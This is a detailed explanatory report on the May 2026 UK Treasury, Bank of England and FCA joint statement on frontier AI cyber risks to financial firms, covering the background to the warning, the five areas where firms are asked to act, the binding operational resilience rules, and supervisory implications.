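# The May 2026 warning by the UK Treasury, Bank of England and FCA on frontier AI and cyber security

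## What was the warning, and who issued it?

On 15 May 2026, HM Treasury (the UK finance ministry), the Bank of England (the central bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber security. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the version on the FCA's website, the three authorities wrote that the cyber capabilities of these models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and scale and at lower cost. They warned that malicious use would increase the threat to firms, customers, markets and financial stability, and they expected the risk to rise as more advanced models appeared. They said firms that had spent too little on basic security were likely to become "progressively more exposed".

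The joint statement is short. Most of it lists the areas in which the authorities wanted firms to act, from board oversight to recovery after an attack. They did not name any AI company or model, and they gave no test results to support the central claim.

The authorities addressed the warning to regulated financial firms and financial market infrastructures (FMIs), which are shared systems such as payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories. It was not addressed to other companies, such as supermarket chains, though they may well run some of the same vulnerable software as banks. Some news reports described a wider audience. Reuters' *UK firms should take steps to limit risks from frontier AI models* (2026) said the advice was for "British companies", and CIR Magazine's *Businesses urged to plan for risks from new AI models* said it was for "UK businesses". The mistake is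 easy to make because the authorities define "firms" early in the text as shorthand for regulated financial firms and FMIs, then use the word without repeating the definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI* correctly referred to "financial services firms".

Even with that correction the audience is large. The FCA regulates the conduct of around 35,500 firms.

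### The authorities and the bodies around them

The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* calls the three signatories the UK's financial authorities. They act together when a disruption could affect the whole sector. The Treasury also designates critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten UK financial stability because so many firms depend on them. The financial regulators then oversee those suppliers.

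The Bank of England supervises FMIs. Through the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank and so did not sign separately, it also supervises about 1,300 banks, insurers and other institutions. A high-street bank answers to both the PRA, which checks that each institution is stable, and the FCA, which checks that firms treat their customers fairly. The Bank of England's *What is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)?* gives the example of the FCA stepping in when a firm misleads consumers. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), another part of the Bank, is responsible for the financial system as a whole. It watches for risks that could spread across the system and can instruct the PRA on managing them.

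The financial authorities can turn to other parts of government for technical knowledge. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK's technical authority on cyber security, and the joint statement directs firms to several of its guides. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier AI models for the government. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and argued that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products.

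The last body, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), is a forum of about 25 members, including banks, insurers, FMIs, the financial authorities and the NCSC. Senior executives of the PRA and of UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, co-chair it. Its members work on problems that no firm can solve alone, and they produce guidance and contingency tools. Firms can choose whether to use these, and the Bank of England says explicitly that they are neither rules nor supervisory expectations. In the joint statement, the authorities told firms to keep up with CMORG's publications and named CMORG as the channel for their own dealings with the industry, so some of the practical advice on frontier AI reaches firms as voluntary guidance.

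### The basic terms, in one banking example

Suppose a bank lets its customers pay bills through an app. When a customer pays a bill, the app sends the bank's server a request containing the amount and the number of the account to debit. The server checks that the customer has logged in, but the programmers left out a check that the account belongs to that customer.

The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker could use. It does no damage on its own and may go unnoticed for years. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability. Here it might be a small program that logs in to a genuine account and then sends payment requests with other people's account numbers. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, in this case by adding the check. Remediation is any way of removing a vulnerability or making it harmless,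 including a patch. If the patch will take a week to write and test, the bank might switch off bill payments in the meantime, or block requests before they reach the server if the account number doesn't match the login.

Finding a flaw like this and turning it into an exploit has usually taken scarce skill. When the AI company Anthropic announced a new model in April, it said that many flaws survive because only a few experts have known how to find and exploit them. Frontier AI matters to banks mainly because it makes that skill easier to obtain. The NCSC defines frontier AI as the most advanced AI systems in development, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). These are general-purpose models, and much of their skill at breaking into software comes from their skill at writing it. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank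 of England, later explained this link to the MP Meg Hillier. The Bank's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* points to improvements in the length and complexity of the software tasks that models can complete. A model that can reason, write code, use tools, recover from its own errors and keep going through a long series of steps has most of what it needs to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

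In the example, such a model could find the missing check, write a program to exploit it, run the program, and correct the program if it failed. The bank's own engineers could use the same model to find the flaw first.

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to its services. The Bank of England assumes that disruptions will sometimes interrupt firms' services, so firms have to do more than keep attackers out. They also have to decide in advance which services matter most and how much disruption to them would be too much.

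The PRA's *Operational resilience* defines an important business service as one whose disruption could pose a risk to the firm's safety and soundness or, for firms that meet certain criteria, to the financial stability of the UK. Insurers must also include services whose disruption could put the protection of policyholders at risk. The PRA distinguishes a service, which delivers a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm, from a business line, which is a collection of services and activities. So "paying a bill through the app" could be an important business service, but "retail banking" could not, because it is too broad for anyone to tell whether it is working.

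The FCA's *Building operational resilience* sets the limit on disruption, called the impact tolerance, at the first point where disruption to an important business service would cause intolerable harm to consumers or risk to market integrity. If a bank sets the tolerance for app payments at 24 hours, an hour's outage on a Sunday morning is a nuisance but falls well within it. An outage of a day and a half breaches it, and by then customers have missed rent payments. The bank must also do the harder work of mapping what the service depends on (the app, the server, the payment system behind it, perhaps an outside cloud supplier) and testing whether it could stay within 24 hours in a severe but plausible scenario. It should fix any weaknesses the tests expose.

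The FPC has set its own tolerance for payments across the whole system. It expects critical payments to go through on the day they fall due, even in a severe but plausible scenario. The FPC would prefer firms to avoid harm by restoring the service promptly, but it accepts that this may sometimes be impossible or even unsafe, and it wants them to prepare alternatives. In its example, a customer's incoming payment has not arrived because the payment system is down, and the bank grants an overdraft so that the customer can still go shopping. The FPC is concerned with harm to the customer and the economy, whatever the state of the server or the cause of the disruption. If the bank's engineers rush out a faulty patch and the app stops working for two days, the bank has missed its tolerance, as it would have if a criminal had taken the app down.

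### The run-up, 7 April to 15 May 2026

The alarm began on 7 April, less than six weeks before the authorities issued their joint statement, when Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, and chained them together so that an attacker with an ordinary user's access could take complete control of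 the machine.

Anthropic sells access to its models, so it had an interest in making this one sound formidable. But it had reported these particular flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched them by the time of the announcement. That is some outside confirmation that the flaws were real.

Anthropic's claim also differs slightly from the one the British authorities made five weeks later. Anthropic ranked only the very best people above its models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The authorities compared models with a "skilled practitioner" in "cyber capabilities" generally, which covers a broader field of work but sets a lower standard.

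Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, mostly large technology and security companies, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The only bank among the named partners was JPMorganChase, which is American. British banks were still waiting for access on 29 May, as Bailey said in Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026).

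Bailey was among the first senior officials to speak publicly about Anthropic's Mythos model. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reports his remarks at Columbia University in New York on Tuesday 14 April, a week after Anthropic published the news. He said the company might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", and he wanted central banks and regulators to work out quickly what the model meant for them. Later that week, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Most had expected to focus on the conflict in the Middle East, but concern over Mythos dominated the discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Bailey, who also chairs the Financial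 Stability Board, a body of global regulators, called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us".

The first collective response from the British financial sector was calmer. CMORG met on Wednesday 22 April to discuss the new models, and its co-chairs, the Bank of England and UK Finance, then said that the industry "is prepared for these developments and emerging cyber risks more broadly". Bloomberg Law headlined its report *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). James (2026) reported the rest of the co-chairs' statement for Reuters. The members agreed that firms should use AI to strengthen their defences and look into automating their response to attacks. The co-chairs also encouraged firms to read recent guidance from the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a global industry group, and promised another meeting in early May with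 a wider range of participants.

By then Mythos was no longer the only model causing concern. AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, and Bailey described that model too as a step change in cyber capability in his letter to Hillier.

On Monday 11 May, Sam Woods, the chief executive of the PRA, warned a UK Finance summit that the newest AI models could well cause "quite significant disruption" in the financial sector. *Britain's bank regulator expects 'quite significant disruption' from latest AI models* (Seers, 2026), a Reuters report, gives the day as Wednesday, but its dateline is 11 May, and UK Finance, which ran the event, lists it for the Monday. CMORG held a webinar on reducing the risks of frontier AI on Thursday 14 May. The joint statement came out the next day and recommended that firms watch the webinar.

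The Bank of England thus endorsed a statement using the word "prepared" on 22 April and one using the phrase "progressively more exposed" on 15 May. The two can be reconciled, since in April the co-chairs were describing the industry as a whole, while in May the authorities were referring to firms that had neglected the basics. But the May statement contains no similar reassurance.

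## What does the statement ask firms to do?

The authorities sort their requests into five domains: governance and strategy, vulnerabilities, third parties, protection, and response and recovery. In most sentences of the text on the FCA website, they write that firms "should" or "should be able to" do something. In three places they ask for less. Firms should consider whether they have appropriate insurance, consider adopting automated and AI-enabled defences, and "read and consider" some recovery practices that the regulators published in October 2025. To do what the authorities ask, a bank must be able to fix serious flaws quickly, but it only has to consider AI-enabled defences and can decide against them.

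### Neglected basics

Before they discuss the domains, the authorities single out firms that "have underinvested in core cyber security fundamentals". They don't say what the fundamentals are, but the regulators' own security tests suggest what they are. In a programme called CBEST, hired testers use real attackers' methods against the live systems of important financial institutions. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) collects the lessons of 13 such tests. The testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets, accounts with more access than they needed, and networks with too few internal barriers. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

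The Bank doesn't say how many of the 13 institutions had each weakness, so the list doesn't show how common each one is. But the problems keep recurring even though regulators watch these institutions closely. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes regulators as saying that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in firms' foundational defences.

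Attackers can guess a weak password without a frontier model, and the authorities don't spell out why AI makes neglect more dangerous. The reason is probably that skilled attackers have limited time, so a firm with poor security may have stayed safe only because nobody capable had tried to attack it. It loses that protection once a model can probe many firms with little effort. This would also explain why the warning uses the word "progressively", since each new model makes attacks easier while the neglected network stays as it was. Good basic security helps even when a model finds a previously unknown flaw, because an attacker who gets through one barrier then meets another. In *A joint regulator warning*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, Berchem adds that a firm with poor security also weakens everyone else's defences.

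HM Treasury's July report, *The Value of Resilience* (2026), suggests that boards may underestimate what is at stake because technical teams often set the security budget and directors see it as one line of IT spending. The Treasury also reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic controls, make about 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Some of that gap probably reflects the sort of organisation that seeks a certificate, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) was blunter, blaming "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI.

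### Governance and strategy

The authorities say firms should ensure that boards and senior managers understand frontier AI risks well enough to set direction and to oversee the staff who control risk. "Ensure" is a strong verb, but "sufficient understanding" is open to wide interpretation. A bank's directors must be able to ask why several hundred flaws on internet-facing systems are still open and judge the answer, but they don't have to know how an exploit works. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) advises that boards should at least receive regular management information on these risks.

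The authorities say spending and staffing "should reflect the emerging threat", and in this context they mention end-of-life systems, which their makers no longer support. When someone finds a flaw in a supported product, the maker writes a patch, and the bank tries to install it before an attacker has a working exploit. An unsupported product usually gets no patch, so the flaw stays open for as long as the bank runs the system. If AI multiplies the number of flaws people find, more of them will build up in the old system. A patch for the current version can also put an older version at greater risk, since it may show attackers where to look in the code they share.

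The NCSC's observations in the CBEST review recall the WannaCry attack of 2017, which spread through a flaw in Windows and badly affected many organisations that had not applied an available patch. With unsupported software, even a diligent organisation may have no patch to apply. Paganini (2026) reports in *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* that the NCSC advises organisations to replace such technology or bring it back into support, especially where outsiders can reach it over the internet. For a bank, that can mean replacing a central system on which dozens of others depend, which takes years and risks outages. Only the board can commit the money for this, which is presumably why the authorities put the point under governance rather than vulnerabilities.

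Insurance is the weakest item in this domain. The authorities ask firms to consider whether their cover is appropriate but don't say what appropriate cover would be. An insurance payment can help a bank survive the cost of an attack, but it doesn't prevent delays to customers' payments, such as rent.

### Identification and risk management of vulnerabilities

Frontier models can quickly find large numbers of vulnerabilities across a firm's systems and help attackers exploit them. The authorities therefore say firms should be able to sort, rank and fix vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale". They also say firms should automate this work where appropriate and limit the operational risks of doing it faster.

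The joint statement recommends a post that the NCSC had published two weeks earlier, *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026). In it, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, says every organisation has built up technical debt, a backlog of technical problems caused by preferring short-term gains to resilient products. He expects AI to expose much of this backlog in a short time, so that organisations will face a rush of updates for all types of software. The Bank of England's version of the statement, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026), lists the post first, ahead of NCSC guides on preparing defenders for frontier AI, using AI models to find vulnerabilities, and managing vulnerabilities in general.

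Suppose a bank's change committee meets once a month and approves 20 patches at a time. If suppliers send 300 in a fortnight, the committee becomes the bottleneck. The bank then needs someone to work out which of the 300 affect systems that face the internet or support an important business service, and someone with the authority to install those patches before the next meeting. The authorities wrote "should be able to", so they are asking for a capability, not for the bank to install all 300 as fast as possible. Trying to do so would be unwise, given the damage a faulty patch can do.

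Remediation also requires more than speed. The CBEST review warns that a quick fix often leaves the underlying weakness in place, such as a poor record of which systems the firm owns. It advises firms to check that a fix works and has reduced their exposure before they treat the problem as closed. A bank that measured only the days from discovery to patch could improve its figures without correcting the underlying weakness or checking that the patch worked.

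### Third parties and open-source software

Firms should "effectively manage" the cyber risks that reach them through suppliers and through open-source software, which is code that anyone may use and alter, and which volunteers often maintain. The authorities say a firm should be able to identify, monitor and manage the outside applications, libraries and services in its networks. A library is ready-made code that programmers build into their own product. A bank's payment app may contain scores of them, some of which arrived inside other libraries without anyone at the bank choosing them. When a flaw in one becomes public, a bank with an accurate list of its libraries can find out the same day whether the app is affected, without its engineers having to search for it.

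A compromised supplier was among the most common attack scenarios in the CBEST tests. The Treasury similarly says in its July report that attackers can use flaws in smaller suppliers to get into larger institutions.

The statement also asks firms to be prepared to deal with vulnerabilities "identified by third parties at scale". That scale can be large. In Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, Lionel Litty, the head of security at Menlo Security, said Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that were found with Claude Mythos, compared with 22 found with an earlier Claude model. Menlo sells browser isolation technology, so Litty has a reason to stress the danger, but the numbers are Mozilla's. A bank receives such fixes bundled into browser updates, so it doesn't have to handle each flaw separately, but it still has to install the updates on every machine.

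A flaw on a supplier's own server is harder to deal with. The bank can't patch it, but it can press the supplier for a fix, disconnect the service or switch to another. Baker McKenzie therefore advises firms to check what their supplier contracts, including those with AI providers, say about service levels, cyber risk and business continuity.

### Protection

The authorities want firms to reduce their attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to get in or go further. They name the familiar tools of access management, network security and data protection. In a bank, good access management means that a criminal who steals a branch employee's password can't use it to reach the payment server. Good network security might mean that the copy of the payment app where programmers test new code has no connection to the live one. Some institutions in the CBEST tests lacked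 that separation. These measures limit what an intruder can do, whether the intruder is a person or an AI model.

The authorities also say firms should consider automated and AI-enabled defences, so that they can respond about as fast as an AI-driven attack moves. A simple example is software that disconnects an infected laptop from the network without waiting for an analyst to read the alert.

Baker McKenzie finds it unclear whether this suggestion applies to every financial firm or only to those that use frontier AI themselves. The wider reading fits the text better, since the authorities don't make this distinction and attackers can use AI against a firm that uses none. Either way, Baker McKenzie sensibly advises firms to write down why they have or haven't adopted such tools, because the record would be their only evidence of having considered them.

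### Response and recovery

Firms should be able to deal with a successful attack and restore their services quickly. For detail, the authorities point to *Effective practices* (2025), which the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published on 20 October 2025, more than five months before Anthropic announced Mythos. On its web page for the document, the Bank encourages all firms and FMIs to review it and consider how to strengthen their own resilience. The document's age matters less than it might seem, because a clean back-up is just as useful whether a person or a model destroyed the original data.

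A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish effective practices on cyber response and recovery capabilities* (2025) explains that the regulators took these practices from the operational resilience self-assessments of systemic firms and FMIs, those whose failure could damage the wider financial system. In these documents, firms set out how well they could keep their services running. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) reports the regulators as saying that the examples came primarily from large, complex firms but that the principles would often be relevant to others. The regulators did not design the practices as a standard. Many of the examples describe what the "most mature" firms do, so even a large bank may not match all of them.

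Aslam (2025), in *Bolstering resilience*, gives a detailed account of the practices, which cover four subjects.

- **Responding to a severe attack.** The leading firms no longer define an impact tolerance only by how long a service is down. They also look at the value and number of transactions, the types of payment and the users affected. A bank that knows which payments matter most can send those first through a smaller back-up system. The best self-assessments also include a plan for telling customers, regulators and others what is happening, with other channels ready in case the attack takes out the firm's own email and phones.
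- **Recovering from one.** Firms are buying immutable back-ups, which nobody can alter or delete once they exist. Some practise a "bare metal" recovery, in which they rebuild a whole system from nothing, without relying on equipment or back-ups that the attacker may have tampered with. Restoring everything can take a long time, so some firms restore the data behind their important business services first. Many also have a third site, separate enough that one attack is unlikely to hit it along with the others.
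- **Coping when a supplier is attacked.** The most mature firms require important suppliers to be as resilient as they are. Where they can't get that assurance, they have four fallbacks: making the supplier build its own capability, switching to another supplier or to their own systems, doing the work by hand for a while, or learning to restore the service themselves after the supplier has lost its data.
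- **Working together.** Firms share knowledge and run joint exercises, many of them through CMORG.

The bare-metal rebuild is probably the most demanding of these for a bank. Staff have to do it in a clean environment and then prove that the restored data is complete and accurate. Many back-ups that seem sound turn out to depend on a server that the attacker would also have wiped.

### What the authorities left out

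The joint statement contains no deadlines or metrics. The authorities want firms to fix vulnerabilities "more quickly", but they don't set a time limit in hours or days for any kind of flaw. They also don't specify what share of systems a firm should cover or how fast a recovery must be to count as quick.

Leaving out patching times is defensible. A flaw that criminals are already exploiting on a bank's login page needs attention within hours, while the same flaw on an isolated test machine can wait. The NCSC likewise recommends ranking updates by risk when a firm can't automate them. A fixed time limit would also have been hard to reconcile with the footnote in which the authorities say they don't intend to introduce new expectations. But without one, a firm can't tell from the text whether it has done enough.

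The statement creates no reporting duties, so firms don't have to submit a plan or tell anyone what they have changed since May. Stricter rules on reporting incidents take effect in March 2027, but they are part of a separate set of FCA, PRA and Bank of England requirements, according to CIR Magazine's *Incoming FCA rules prompt call to test cyber response*.

The authorities don't ask AI developers to do anything, such as test their models, restrict who can use them or give banks early access for defence. This is because they were writing to financial firms, but it leaves all the adjustment to the firms that could be attacked.

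The statement also doesn't distinguish between firms by size. The same wording applies to a global bank and a small investment adviser, with no guidance on how the adviser might scale the measures down. The authorities say very little about the risks of a firm's own AI. Baker McKenzie suspects that the FCA may also be worried about AI acting in unforeseen ways and creating new vulnerabilities. The closest the statement comes to this is its instruction to limit the operational risks of faster and more automated repairs.

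### A board paper for a mid-sized insurer

A hypothetical insurer with £2 billion a year in revenue sells home and motor policies. Its important business services include paying claims and sending help to customers with burst pipes or broken-down cars. It keeps its policy records on a database that the maker stopped supporting two years ago. In September its directors ask for a paper on how the company is responding to the joint statement. Hopkins (2026) says in *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* that firms need "reassessment rather than reinvention", so the directors' paper can start from the company's existing cyber plans and examine how well they would work against a faster and more automated attacker.

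The paper would first have to explain the threat in terms the directors can use and say what figures they will see at each future meeting. It would then have to give the cost of replacing the database, the cost of extended support if anyone still offers it, and an honest account of how far the company can isolate the database in the meantime. It would also have to say which of the two important services would stop if an attacker destroyed the database.

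The insurer should review its own cyber cover. The Treasury's July report includes KPMG's modelling of annual ransomware losses. For financial firms with revenue of between £1 billion and £10 billion, the average loss is £9.8 million, the median is zero, and the loss in the worst year in a hundred is £232 million. If the insurer has £50 million of cover, that is about five times the average loss but £182 million less than the loss in the worst year. These figures are rough. The insurer's revenue is near the bottom of a wide band, so its own worst case may be smaller. But KPMG used losses from 2008 to 2025, before models like Mythos, and the next decade may be worse. The paper should also state whether the policy would pay out for an attack through unsupported software.

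The part on vulnerabilities needs numbers from the company's own systems showing how many serious flaws are open, how old they are, and how long the last ten took to fix. The authorities set no patching times, so the directors would have to approve their own, perhaps 48 hours for a serious flaw on an internet-facing system. They should also decide who may install an emergency patch at a weekend, and who may reverse it if the claims system stops working.

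The insurer probably depends on a claims software company, a cloud provider and a network of garages and plumbers. For each important supplier, the paper should set out what the company knows about its security and which of the four fallbacks would apply. If the company has a printed list of plumbers, phoning them is a good manual workaround for a few days. On protection, the directors would want to know who can access the policy database and whether they all need to. They would also need a recommendation for or against AI-enabled defences, with reasons.

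For recovery, the paper could use the three questions for boards that Lewis (2025), in *Regulators publish guidance on cyber response and recovery*, takes from the October document. How sure is the company that it can deliver its important business services within their impact tolerances? Are its test scenarios severe enough? Does it have a clear plan for restoring and rebuilding its systems and data? The insurer might replace a single three-day limit on claims outages with two, so that emergency help resumes within hours while ordinary payments may take longer. It may not be able to justify a third data site, and the regulators told firms to take their size and business into account. An immutable copy of the policy and claims records costs far less. If nobody has rebuilt the claims system from an empty machine, the paper should give a date for trying it.

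## Does the statement bind firms?

The joint statement has no legal force of its own. The regulators can fine a bank for breaking a rule, but not for ignoring the statement. The authorities say in a footnote that it "is not intended to introduce new expectations" and only brings together existing messages.

In the main text on the FCA website, though, the authorities write that firms "need to take action" to plan for and reduce the cyber risks of frontier AI. That is firmer than the "should" of most other sentences. The two passages are compatible because the authorities say firms need to act "in line with our operational resilience rules and expectations", so the obligation comes from rules that were already in force. If a bank does nothing about frontier AI and breaks one of those rules as a result, the regulators can punish it for that breach.

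The authorities also had a practical reason to include the footnote. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulators normally have to consult the public and publish a cost-benefit analysis before they make a rule, though they can skip this when delay would do harm. If the authorities had imposed new duties without consultation in the few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, firms could have challenged them.

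The RegTech Analyst headline *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* is wrong, because the footnote shows that the statement does not set rules. The article itself describes only "active steps" that the authorities expect firms to take.

### The rules that do bind

The most important rules are the PRA's and the FCA's on operational resilience, which took effect on 31 March 2022. They legally require firms to identify their important business services, set impact tolerances, map what each service depends on and test the services in severe but plausible scenarios. Every tolerance must include a length of time. Firms must record this work in a self-assessment, which their board has to approve and the regulators can ask to see. They must also review their list of services and their tolerances at least once a year.

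Firms' main duty is to be able to stay within the tolerances. They had until 31 March 2025 to achieve this, so the law firm BCLP describes 2026 as the first full year of "steady-state" expectations. A bank that finds it would need three days to restore a service with a one-day tolerance can no longer say that it is still working on the problem.

These rules don't mention frontier AI, but they apply whatever stops the service. In its testing guidance, the FCA suggests that firms consider scenarios such as the corruption or deletion of critical data and the loss of a supplier. AI-driven attacks could cause either.

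But the rules cover far fewer firms than the joint statement does. They apply to banks, building societies, the larger insurers and investment firms, investment exchanges, and payment and electronic money companies. The Bank of England has parallel requirements for FMIs. Most firms the FCA regulates are outside the rules, including the typical small investment adviser. The authorities tell these firms to act in line with "our operational resilience rules", even though those rules don't apply to them. The firms do have to follow the FCA's general principle that they must organise their affairs responsibly and have adequate systems for managing risk. An adviser that lost its clients' records because it never made a back-up would probably breach that principle. It is much harder to say whether the principle requires the adviser to do anything in particular about frontier AI.

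Outsourcing rules also bind many firms. A bank can pay another company to run its payment server, but it stays responsible to the regulators for the result. For important functions, its contract must let both the bank and the regulators inspect the supplier's work, and the bank must have a plan for continuing if the supplier fails or the contract ends. So a bank can't excuse a long outage by showing that the flaw was in someone else's software.

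The third set of rules makes individuals accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. In a large bank, one senior manager, usually the chief operating officer, is responsible for technology and internal operations. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can take action against that manager personally, but a successful attack isn't enough to make the manager liable. The regulators have to show that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to keep the bank from breaking the rule.

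Firms that breach these duties can be fined, as TSB, a British high-street bank, was. In April 2018 TSB moved its services to a new computer system run by a sister company, and the system failed. Many customers couldn't use their accounts properly, and the bank didn't return to normal until that December. In December 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined TSB a total of £48.65 million for poor management of operational risk, including the risks of outsourcing. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier properly.

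Nobody had attacked TSB. The operational resilience rules didn't exist in 2018, so the regulators fined the bank under older, more general requirements. They could do the same after an AI-driven attack, without any rule that mentions AI. But they took more than four years to fine TSB, so the questions supervisors ask while a firm can still fix its problems probably matter more than the threat of a fine.

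According to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026), proposals made in October would significantly reduce the number of roles that require enhanced checks by the regulators. Fewer checks on appointments wouldn't by themselves change the duties of the person in charge of a bank's technology.

### How a supervisor could use the statement

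The joint statement is most likely to affect firms through the rule that they must be able to stay within their impact tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The regulators don't give firms a complete list of these scenarios, and what counts as plausible depends on what attackers can do. If attackers become more capable, a firm may have to prepare for more, even though the rule hasn't changed.

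Suppose the bank from earlier in the report, which allows at most 24 hours of disruption to payments through its app, ran a test in 2025 in which criminals exploited one flaw and took down one server. Its engineers restored payments in 14 hours, so it passed. In June 2026 a supervisor asks what would happen if an attacker used a frontier model to find several flaws and took down the back-up server at the same time. The engineers estimate that restoring payments would take 40 hours. If that scenario is plausible, the bank can't stay within its tolerance and has to act.

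Before 15 May the bank might have replied that an attacker that capable was far-fetched. That is now difficult to argue to the PRA, because the Bank of England has jointly stated that frontier models already outperform a skilled practitioner. The bank could still argue that the supervisor's scenario is unrealistic if it has evidence that its back-up server is isolated well enough. The joint statement doesn't settle that question.

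Firms had some notice of this even before Mythos. When the regulators published practices in October 2025, they observed that firms increasingly saw severe cyber attacks as plausible, according to Regulation Tomorrow. CMORG's AI Taskforce had also published two severe but plausible scenarios, in which attackers use new AI technologies, for firms to test themselves against. Both are voluntary, but a bank that had used neither by the end of 2026 would have trouble explaining why.

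The statement could matter similarly for individual managers. After a breach, the regulators would ask what a reasonable person in the manager's job would have done, which depends partly on what the manager knew. A chief operating officer who received the warning in May, asked for money to replace an unsupported system and kept a record of the board's refusal would be in a much better position than one who received the warning but didn't read it.

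Before considering a fine, supervisors can ask a firm for its self-assessment, question its directors, or order a review by outside experts at the firm's expense. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA Outlines Supervisory Priorities For 2026*, the PRA has already included operational resilience in its annual letters to the chief executives of banks. It told them to read the letters alongside the feedback from their periodic summary meetings, in which the PRA gives each firm an individual assessment. The PRA plans to hold these meetings only every two years, and frontier models improve quickly, so supervisors will probably have to raise operational resilience between meetings.

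Law firms read the statement in much the same way. Baker McKenzie told clients that it contains no new regulatory requirements but is "a clear supervisory signal" about how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing ones. Hopkins wrote that it was less about new requirements than about "recalibrating" how firms already deal with cyber risk. Law firms earn money from worried clients, so they have some reason to emphasise the signal over the footnote. Still, their reading seems right, because it would be odd for three authorities to issue a joint warning and then disregard it when they examined a bank.

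The subtitle of Hopkins's article, "regulators signal heightened expectations", seems to conflict with the authorities' claim in a footnote that they introduced no new ones. Firms are still expected to withstand severe but plausible attacks, as they were in 2022, but meeting that standard now takes more work, and in that sense expectations have risen. An official made this point openly more than ten years ago, in a speech quoted by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright: "Just as the threat evolves and adapts, so will our expectations."

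The statement sets no patching times, so a supervisor can't use it to show that nine days, for example, was too long to leave a particular flaw open. For that, the supervisor would need the firm's own policy, or evidence that the delay put an important business service at risk.

### The dispute over guidance and rules

In January 2026, four months before the warning, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, chaired by Meg Hillier, published a report on AI in financial services. The committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for taking a "wait and see" approach, which it said could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to firms'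 use of AI and what senior managers must do to be accountable for that use. It asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the same date.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied to Hillier on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the phrase "wait and see" and described the Bank's work on AI. In 2022 it had published a discussion paper with the FCA on how existing rules applied to AI. Many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to adopting AI safely, though some said guidance or examples of best practice would help because the technology was changing quickly. In 2023 the PRA had issued principles for how banks should manage the risks of their models. These applied to any technology but included points relevant to AI. Late in 2025 the Bank had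 held three round tables with regulated firms, and it was working with AISI on the risks that AI agents might pose to financial stability.

She argued for this approach on the grounds that AI was developing so fast that regulation had to be flexible and focused on outcomes. She said, however, that the Bank was keeping under review whether "further action or guardrails" might be needed, and would "not hesitate to act when justified".

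Much of Breeden's evidence doesn't really answer the charge that the Bank was taking a wait-and-see approach. Surveys, round tables and monitoring show that the Bank was paying attention, but it could have done all of that while waiting to act. She also wrote that the industry had specifically welcomed the PRA's approach. This is useful evidence that firms could work with the rules, but it does little to show that the rules protected the public, since firms seldom ask for stricter ones.

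Anthropic announced Mythos six days after she sent the letter. The authorities' joint warning in May was quick by regulators' standards, which counts against the idea that they were simply waiting. But it gave firms no new duties, so it was consistent with the policy the MPs had criticised.

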